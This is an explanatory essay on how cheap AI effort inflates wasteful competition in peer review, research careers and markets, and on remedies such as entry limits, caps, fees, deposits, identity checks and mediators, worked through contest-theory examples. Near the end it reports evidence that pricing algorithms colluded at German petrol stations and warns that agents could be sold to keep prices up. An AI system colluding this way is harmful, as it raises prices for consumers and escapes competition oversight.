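Arbuzov and colleagues propose that conferences review papers in stages. An AI check would reject the weakest fifth, researchers would rank short summaries of the rest, and only the top 30% of submissions would get full reviews. In their simulation, this takes 3.4 hours per paper instead of 6, and it accepts 95.5% of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% now. However, the simulation assumes that researchers can judge a summary about as accurately as reviewers now judge a full paper, which nobody has measured. Papers rejected before full review would get no written comments.

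### Unpaid reviewers

An employer pays for its own screening, but conference reviewers are mostly unpaid researchers who also submit papers. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, point out that journals, which also rely on unpaid reviewers, can't attract more of them by raising wages. They describe a feedback loop that threatens the whole system, in which more submissions make reviews less reliable, which gives weak papers a better chance and so attracts even more submissions.

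Many conferences therefore require authors to review. For 2026, ICLR required every paper to have an author who would review at least three others, but exempted papers by newcomers. If each paper needs three reviews and 20% of papers come without a reviewer, the other papers' authors must write an average of 3.75 reviews per paper. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewing workload requirement starting from February cycle* sets the load at four reviews per submission, with a maximum of 16 from any one volunteer. In May 2026, ACL Rolling Review had to increase this load after authors had already submitted, and also lower its standards for reviewers. Its editors warned that both steps could make reviews worse.

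Conferences can also reward reviewers. In 2026, ICML, a third large machine-learning conference, offered free registration to the best 25% of its reviewers. A submission fee could also pay reviewers. At a hypothetical rate of $50 an hour, six hours of reviewing would cost $300 per paper. With that fee, an author with a 5% chance of acceptance would submit only if acceptance was worth at least $6,000. However, some researchers with good papers couldn't afford the fee.

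### Losing papers still have some value

Not all the effort behind rejected papers is wasted. Unlike a rejected cover letter, which is rarely useful again, a rejected paper contains research that its authors can improve with the reviewers' comments and submit elsewhere. Preparing to compete can also improve the research. ICLR (2026) reports a survey of authors who had used Google's AI feedback tool before submitting to ICML. Of those with experimental results, 31% said that the feedback had led them to run new experiments, and 35.4% of those with theoretical results said that it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. These figures are self-reported, and Google helped write the announcement.

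Reviewers must repeat their work each time a paper is resubmitted, however. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, a paper ranked between the top 10% and the top 25% has a 51% chance of acceptance. If its authors kept resubmitting it unchanged to similar conferences, it would need about two rounds and 12 hours of reviewing on average to be accepted.

### Competing for a research career

Papers also help people get research jobs. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* models research assistants who accept low pay before a PhD in the hope of a strong recommendation letter. In the model, every supervisor adopts AI and gets more work out of each assistant, but the number of places on top PhD programmes stays the same. If there are 100 places, doubling the number of strong letters from 200 to 400 cuts the chance of admission with each letter from 50% to 25%, and nobody's relative standing improves.

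It is reasonable to assume a fixed number of places in the short run. It is less clear that everyone gains equally, because elsewhere in the same model AI helps able and weaker assistants to different degrees. The number of strong letters may not rise. Supervisors in the model protect their reputations by reserving strong letters for able assistants, and AI doesn't create more able assistants. Supervisors could raise their standards, and assistants would then do more work for the same chance. Some of that work would be useful to other researchers, offsetting part of the loss.

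The model's prediction about pay seems to be backwards. In the model, when letters lose value, wages must fall or the work must get easier to keep assistants willing to take the job. But if a PhD place is worth $100,000 to an assistant, cutting the chance of getting one from 50% to 25% makes the job worth $25,000 less. Supervisors would have to pay more to attract the same people, unless AI made the work easy enough to make up the difference.

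The race also began long before language models. Between the 1970s and the early 2010s, submissions to the top five economics journals nearly doubled, acceptance rates fell from about 15% to 6%, and published papers became almost three times as long. To test whether AI is speeding this up, the paper proposes checking whether assistants' success in reaching top programmes stays flat while the work expected of them grows. Flat success would be weak evidence, because a fixed number of places would keep total admissions flat whatever AI did. Comparing how much research was completed by applicants admitted before and after AI tools became common would be more informative.

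## Rules that could reduce the waste

The remedies already tried in these markets work in different ways. The NIH limit cuts the number of entries. Batch auctions make speed less decisive, while priority auctions on blockchains turn some of the spending on speed into a payment. Preference signals and delivery-based credit give whoever chooses the winner information other than effort to judge by. Contest theory predicts how each kind of rule affects waste and how often the best contestant wins, and a rule that improves one often worsens the other.

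### Fewer entrants

Limiting entry saves contestants' effort only in some contests. In a lottery contest for $1,000, cutting the number of entrants from ten to two lowers total spending from $900 to $500. In an all-pay auction between equals, the same cut saves nothing, because two rivals together already spend as much as the prize is worth, on average. Judging costs less in both cases. But if the limit excludes entrants at random, the best one left is likely to be less able. When ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten entrants averages 0.91 and the best of two averages 0.67.

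A shortlist avoids that loss if the judge already knows roughly how able people are. *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that ranks everyone who registers, admits the top few and tells them how able the best excluded person was. The finalists then compete for a prize, and abler finalists need less effort to reach any given level of performance. The best entry is strongest with a shortlist of two, and in a very large field it is a third better than with no shortlist. Two finalists from such a field are almost equally able, so each performs at a random level between zero and the highest level worth reaching for the prize. The better of their two entries averages two-thirds of that maximum, while the best entry averages half of it when everyone competes.

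Total performance is the same for every shortlist size, and the model implies that total spending is too. With ten contestants of evenly spread ability, spending averages 90% of the prize whether the platform admits two or all ten, because the finalists do the extra work that the others would have done. A shortlist therefore saves the judge time but doesn't reduce the contestants' total effort, and it depends on a record of ability that applicants can't easily manipulate.

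### More prizes

Suppose a sponsor replaces one $1,000 prize with five prizes of $200, and nobody can win more than one. In the lottery version, the sponsor draws five tickets in turn and removes all of a winner's other tickets after each draw. With ten contestants, buying 1% more tickets raises the chance of winning the first draw by 0.9%. It raises the chance of winning the fifth by only 0.35%, because someone with more tickets is more likely to have won already. For *k* equal prizes worth *V* in total, this gives

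```
total spending = (V/k) * sum for j = 1 to k of
                 [ 1 - 1/n - 1/(n-1) - ... - 1/(n-j+1) ]
```

Frankel and Kartik's signalling tournament works out to the same totals when ability is evenly spread and σ = 1. The ablest candidates always win there, so it also shows what happens to selection:

| Prizes for ten contestants | Total spending | Average ability of winners |
|---|---|---|
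| One of $1,000 | $900 | 0.91 |
| Two of $500 | $844 | 0.86 |
| Five of $200 | $646 | 0.73 |
| Nine of $111 | $214 | 0.55 |

Splitting the prize reduces spending only if each contestant can win just one of the smaller prizes. If all ten contestants can enter five separate $200 contests, together they spend $180 on each contest and $900 in total, as before. Splitting also works better for prize money and grants than for jobs. Offering a smaller prize reduces spending too, but contestants still spend the same share of its value. Halving the prize, for example, halves the spending.

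A sponsor who wants the effort should instead offer a single prize. Liu and colleagues find that this produces both the best top entry and the most total performance.

### Less decisive effort

Judges can lower *r* in the Tullock formula by making the result depend more on luck, for example by picking the winner at random from entries of similar quality. With ten equal contestants and a $1,000 prize, total spending is $900 at *r* = 1, $450 at *r* = 0.5 and $225 at *r* = 0.25.

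When rivals value the prize equally, it makes no difference who wins. The table below shows two contests between rivals who value it differently. A values the prize at $1,000 in both, while B values it at $500 in one and $100 in the other. The net value is what the prize is worth to the winner, on average, minus what both rivals spend.

| *r* | B values it at $500: spending, A wins, net value | B values it at $100: spending, A wins, net value |
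|---|---|---|
| 1 | $333, 67%, $500 | $91, 91%, $827 |
| 0.5 | $182, 59%, $611 | $100, 76%, $683 |
| 0 | $0, 50%, $750 | $0, 50%, $550 |

When the rivals are fairly close in ability, the effort saved by adding luck outweighs the loss from sometimes picking the weaker agent, and tossing a coin works best. When they are far apart, luck does more harm than good, and halving *r* even raises total effort slightly, because B now has enough of a chance to try harder.

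When *r* = 1, the loss from poor selection is limited. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2026) cites a proof that, on average, the prize is worth at least three-quarters as much to the winner as to the contestant who values it most.

### Caps on effort

A limit on what each contestant can spend sounds like a sure way to reduce the total. Che and Gale, in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, show that it can do the reverse in an all-pay auction between two unequal bidders. Suppose again that the prize is worth $1,000 to the stronger bidder and $500 to the weaker:

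| Cap on each bidder | Average total spending | Stronger bidder wins | Net value if all spending is waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or $300 | $375 | 75% | $500 |
| $240 | $480 | 50% | $270 |
| $100 | $200 | 50% | $550 |

Without a cap, the stronger bidder can bid more than the weaker one is willing to pay, so the weaker one often stays out. Under a cap of $240, the weaker bidder can match the stronger one's highest bid. If both bid the maximum, the weaker bidder has an even chance at $500, which is worth $250 and costs $240, so both bid $240 every time. In this example, a cap does more good than harm only if it is below $125. If the spending is a transfer, such as a campaign contribution, no cap helps, because there is no waste to reduce and the weaker bidder wins more often.

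A cap on bids can also draw in contestants who would otherwise have stayed out. If a contestant faces nine rivals who each value the prize at about $500, a cap of $49 makes it worthwhile for all ten to bid the maximum, and they spend $490 in total.

These results depend on having only a few bidders, who start out unequal. According to Che and Gale, it matters much less whether the bidders know each other's exact values. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, a reply to Che and Gale, finds that a lower cap always reduces expected spending, averaged over all the values the bidders might have. Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Bid Caps in Contests*, reach a similar conclusion for contests with many entrants and prizes. If each unit of effort costs the same, any cap that binds reduces total spending. Contestants in a large field all face nearly the same competition, so a slightly lower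 cap can't bring a discouraged rival back in. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, as it often does for people, some caps still raise the total. Large fields and constant unit costs are both plausible for AI agents, which makes caps more promising for them than Che and Gale's example suggests.

Olszewski and Siegel also study soft caps, which let contestants exceed the limit at an extra cost. In large contests, soft caps always reduce effort, but they don't reduce contestants' total costs, because contestants will still give up as much for the same prizes. A soft cap therefore saves resources only if the extra cost is a payment to somebody.

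### Contests with several rounds

A sponsor can also spread a contest over several rounds. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies two equal players who compete in a series of small contests, with one prize for the overall winner.

Take a best-of-three for $1,000 in which each round is a lottery contest. If the score reaches 1–1, the last round is an ordinary contest for $1,000, so each player spends $250 and expects a net gain of $250. At 1–0, the leader gains $750 by winning the round now, since winning gives $1,000 and losing leaves an expected $250. The other player gains only about $250. That imbalance discourages both, and they spend about $188 on the second round between them. Working back to the start gives the average total for the whole contest, and the same method works for other formats:

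| Format | Average total spending |
|---|---|
| One round | $500 |
| First to lead by two rounds | $628 |
| Best of three | $641 |
| First to win two rounds in a row | $684 |

Extra rounds raise total spending in all these cases. Deng and colleagues prove that in a best-of series or a race to build a lead, total spending stays below the full prize by a fixed margin, however long the contest lasts. An early win keeps its value, so a player who falls far behind more or less gives up. When the winner needs many consecutive wins, a single loss wipes out the lead, so nobody gives up and total spending approaches the full prize. Random resets to the starting score have the same effect.

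A product ranking that a platform recalculates from scratch every day may work like these resets and keep sellers rewriting their listings. Letting past results count for longer could save effort, but it would also protect a seller who got ahead by luck. Deng and colleagues assume equal players, so their results don't show which format picks the better player.

### Fees, auctioned places and deposits

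A fee on effort leaves contestants paying as much as before but changes where the money goes. In the earlier example of cheap agents, two rivals produced 5,000 units of effort at ten cents each for a $1,000 prize. Suppose the sponsor adds a fee of 90 cents per unit. A unit now costs a dollar, so the rivals cut back to 500 units. They still spend $500, but only $50 of it pays for computing, and the other $450 goes to the sponsor. In general,

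```
resources used up = total spending * c / (c + fee)
```

where *c* is the cost of a unit before the fee. This works wherever a sponsor can count units of effort, such as messages, applications or transactions.

The fee also shrinks the advantage of an efficient contestant. If A's effort costs ten cents a unit and B's costs a dollar, A wins 91% of the time without the fee. A fee of 90 cents a unit raises their costs to $1 and $1.90, and A then wins 66% of the time. This is a drawback if the more efficient contestant is also the better one, because the better contestant then wins less often.

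An entry fee limits the number of contestants instead. The table returns to the earlier free-entry example, a $1,000 lottery contest with a judge who spends $5 on each entrant, but now the sponsor collects the cost of entry as a fee:

| Entry fee | Entrants | Fees collected | Effort | Judge's bill | Effort plus judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 100 | $10 | $990 | $500 | $1,490 |
| $10 | 10 | $100 | $900 | $50 | $950 |
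| $40 | 5 | $200 | $800 | $25 | $825 |
| $250 | 2 | $500 | $500 | $10 | $510 |

Contestants pay $1,000 in every row. At the highest fee, half of that is a transfer, and total waste is about a third of what it is at the lowest fee. If the sponsor adds the fees to the prize, contestants compete harder, which cancels some of the saving.

The sponsor may not know what fee to set, but it could auction the places instead. *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1996) analyses such auctions and finds that the best number of contestants for the sponsor is two in many research tournaments. In the $1,000 contest, each of two places is worth $250, so an auction could raise up to $500. If abler contestants expect to gain more from a place, the bids also help the sponsor choose among the contestants. But a place is worth less against a strong rival, so bidders have to guess who else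 will get in.

A refundable deposit charges mainly the contestants who waste the judge's time. If a bug bounty pays $500 for a genuine flaw, an agent whose reports are right 2% of the time expects $10 from each one, so sending them is profitable if each costs ten cents to generate. If the company also requires a $20 deposit with each report and returns it when the flaw is real, the agent expects to lose $19.60 of the deposit, and sending the report is no longer profitable. A researcher who is right 80% of the time loses $4 of the deposit on average and still expects to make $396. The break-even success rate is about 4%.

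The deposit is a costly signal, but a forfeited deposit only moves money from one party to another, so it can separate good reports from bad ones without using up much effort. However, the company decides whether a report is genuine, and it keeps the deposit when it rejects one. Sending forfeited deposits to a third party would remove that incentive to reject reports. Reporters would still lose money for honest mistakes, which could discourage them from reporting flaws they aren't sure about.

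The main objection to fees and deposits is that a dollar matters more to some people than to others. Someone for whom each dollar matters twice as much behaves like a contestant who values the prize half as much. In a lottery contest against an equally able but richer rival, that person wins a third of the time instead of half. Contests of effort can be unfair too, because people with long working hours or children have less time to compete. A platform could protect most individuals by giving everyone a few free entries and charging only for more, but this would encourage owners to enter under several names.

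### When a contest is worth its waste

Rules that reduce effort can also remove the information that effort reveals. Frankel and Kartik ask when that information is worth the effort by comparing full signalling, in which employers learn every worker's exact quality, with no signalling, in which they know only the average quality.

In their model, quality matters because employers invest more in better workers. Suppose a worker of quality θ produces 2θ√*x* dollars when the employer invests *x* dollars in tools and training. The best investment is θ² dollars, which leaves a surplus of θ² dollars. An employer who knows that a worker's quality is 10 invests $100, gets $200 of output and has $100 left. Because employers compete for workers, that $100 goes to the worker as pay. An employer who knows only the average quality invests too little in the best workers and too much in the worst.

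The surplus rises with the square of quality, so β = 2. If σ is also 2, signalling uses up half the surplus. With an average quality of 10, the average surplus per worker is:

| Standard deviation of quality | Quality known for free | Full signalling | No signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $125 | $62.50 | $100 |
| 10 | $200 | $100 | $100 |
| 15 | $325 | $162.50 | $100 |

Signalling is worth its waste only if the standard deviation of worker quality is larger than the average, so a few workers must be far better than the rest. When quality is spread evenly from zero upwards, the standard deviation is only 58% of the average, and signalling is worthwhile only if σ is above 6. If AI lowers σ to 0.5, the standard deviation must be more than twice the average.

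An employer can also look for a cheaper source of information. In the middle row, a test that revealed quality for less than $100 a worker would be better than both signalling and no signalling. This is a reason to use supervised tests and delivery records, even if they cost more than reading applications.

Frankel and Kartik relate their comparison to work by Hartline and Roughgarden (2008) and Chakravarty and Kaplan (2013) on allocating a prize when people can show how much they value it only by wasting resources, such as time in a queue. In the earlier contest, two people are each equally likely to value the prize at anything up to $1,000. It is worth $667 to the winner on average, but the two contestants together waste half of that, which leaves $333. With ten people, the contest leaves only $91. A random draw leaves $500 in both cases. If the sponsor could collect the same spending as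 money, society would keep the full $667 with two people and $909 with ten.

The contest does better than the draw when a few people value the place far more than everyone else does. The two do equally well, for any number of people, when values follow an exponential distribution. The standard deviation of that distribution equals its average, which was also the dividing line in the signalling example.

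### One owner, many agents

A random draw or a limit per entrant is fair only if each entrant is a separate person or firm. AI agents make that hard to check, because one owner can run thousands of them. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) distinguishes principals, the real economic actors, from identities, the names that appear in the market. An identity is a Sybil if its principal controls at least one other identity.

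*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) gives an example of a $10 reward that goes to one identity at random. If the other owners have three identities in total and each identity costs ten cents, an owner with one identity expects a net gain of $2.40. A second identity raises this to $3.80, and the expected gain peaks at roughly $6.80 with about 14 identities.

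The draw was meant to make effort useless, but it has become a lottery contest in which each identity counts as a ticket. If four owners play this way, they create about 75 identities between them and spend a total of $7.50 competing for the $10 reward.

Limits fail in a similar way, since a cap of six applications per agent allows 60 from an owner with ten agents. An owner with two strong agents could take both places on a shortlist of two and then win with almost no effort. *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (2020) points out that prices that rise with each purchase are also vulnerable. If the first application costs $1, the second $2 and so on, 20 applications cost $210 under one name and $20 under 20 names. With a flat fee or deposit on each application, the total is the same however many names the owner uses.

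In a Tullock contest at *r* = 1, splitting effort gains nothing. Suppose an owner divides its effort into *e1* and *e2* under two names, and the rivals' effort adds up to *R*. The combined chance of winning is

```
e1/(e1+e2+R) + e2/(e1+e2+R)  =  (e1+e2)/(e1+e2+R)
```

which is the same as under one name. Garimidi and colleagues use this to design an auction for blockchain services that works without knowing who the bidders are. The result doesn't hold for other values of *r*. If an owner and a rival each put in 100 units of effort, the owner's chance of winning is:

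| *r* | One identity | Same effort split over four identities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random draw) | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% |

Lowering *r* below 1 to save effort rewards contestants for creating false identities, while raising it above 1 rewards them for merging. At *r* = 2, two contestants who each put in 50 units of effort have a combined one-in-three chance of winning against a rival who puts in 100. If they merge, their chance rises to one in two.

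Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, prove a general version of this for the rewards that blockchains pay to miners. The proportional rule (*r* = 1) is the only one that treats all miners alike, always pays out the whole reward and never lets miners profit by splitting or merging. This assumes that miners care only about their average reward. If they dislike risk, they still have a reason to pool their efforts and share the winnings.

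Reliable identity checks would let a sponsor use rules that fail without them, such as random draws, free allowances, caps per owner and a limit of one prize each. Even an imperfect check helps by making each identity more expensive. In the $10 example, a second identity is no longer worthwhile once identities cost more than $1.50 each. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009), which studies online communities where members earn credits by helping each other, finds that modest costs may deter typical users as long as few others cheat. As more people have false identities, honest members do worse and have more reason to start cheating, so the paper recommends acting early.

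Hadfield and Koh point out that no general system for registering AI agents exists yet. One option is to tie every agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. However, the law rarely holds people liable for actions they couldn't foresee, and agents often act on very general instructions. Another option is to treat agents as legal persons, like corporations, with assets that a court could seize. Those assets could compensate people the agent harmed, but legal personhood wouldn't by itself stop one owner from setting up a hundred agents. For contests, a register has to show who ultimately owns each agent, though it would still miss owners who register agents under other people's names.

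### Agreements and mediators

Contestants could also save effort by agreeing to spend less. In the two-person lottery for $1,000, if both spend $25 instead of the usual $250, each expects a net gain of $475 instead of $250. But either could then raise its expected gain to about $709 by secretly spending $133.

Software may be able to enforce the agreement. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that can read each other's code before they act. Each agent's program could be "spend $25 if the rival runs this same program, and $250 otherwise". An owner who changes the program then faces a rival spending $250 and can expect a net gain of no more than $250, so neither owner has a reason to change it. This requires proof that the displayed code is the code that runs. Low spending also attracts newcomers, because a third contestant outside the agreement could spend $174 against the other two and expect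 a net gain of about $603.

A mediator is an outside party that changes the rules or incentives for everyone. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue that mediators should influence which agents people choose to deploy. In their invented example, two firms' agents negotiate a contract, and one firm can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the negotiation more efficient but also gives that firm a larger share. When each firm chooses what is best for itself, their combined gain is 7.80. If the platform bans the tool, it rises to 8.47. The firm that would have used the tool gets slightly less, 3.85 instead of 3.90, so it has reason to resist the ban. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that some interventions would do harm, for instance by blocking useful tools, and that mediators need a way to tell when one is justified.

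They also suggest that a mediator could promise payments or recommend actions. In another of their examples, two agents can't work together unless they use the same message format, but they prefer different ones. The mediator tosses a coin and tells both which format to use. Both obey, because a mismatch would be worse for them than using the less convenient format. A coin toss wouldn't settle a contest this way, because a loser told to spend nothing could spend a dollar and take the prize if the winner trusted it to obey. The toss would work only if the sponsor used it to award the prize.

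The same methods can support collusion. Hadfield and Koh cite evidence of collusion between pricing algorithms at Germany's petrol stations. They also warn that a company could sell competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices up, without the firms making an agreement.

An agreement between agents, like restraint by a single agent, helps only if it prevents waste. Research groups that agree to submit one proposal each instead of five save their own time and the reviewers'. But a funder can impose that limit, so the applicants' agents don't need to negotiate it.
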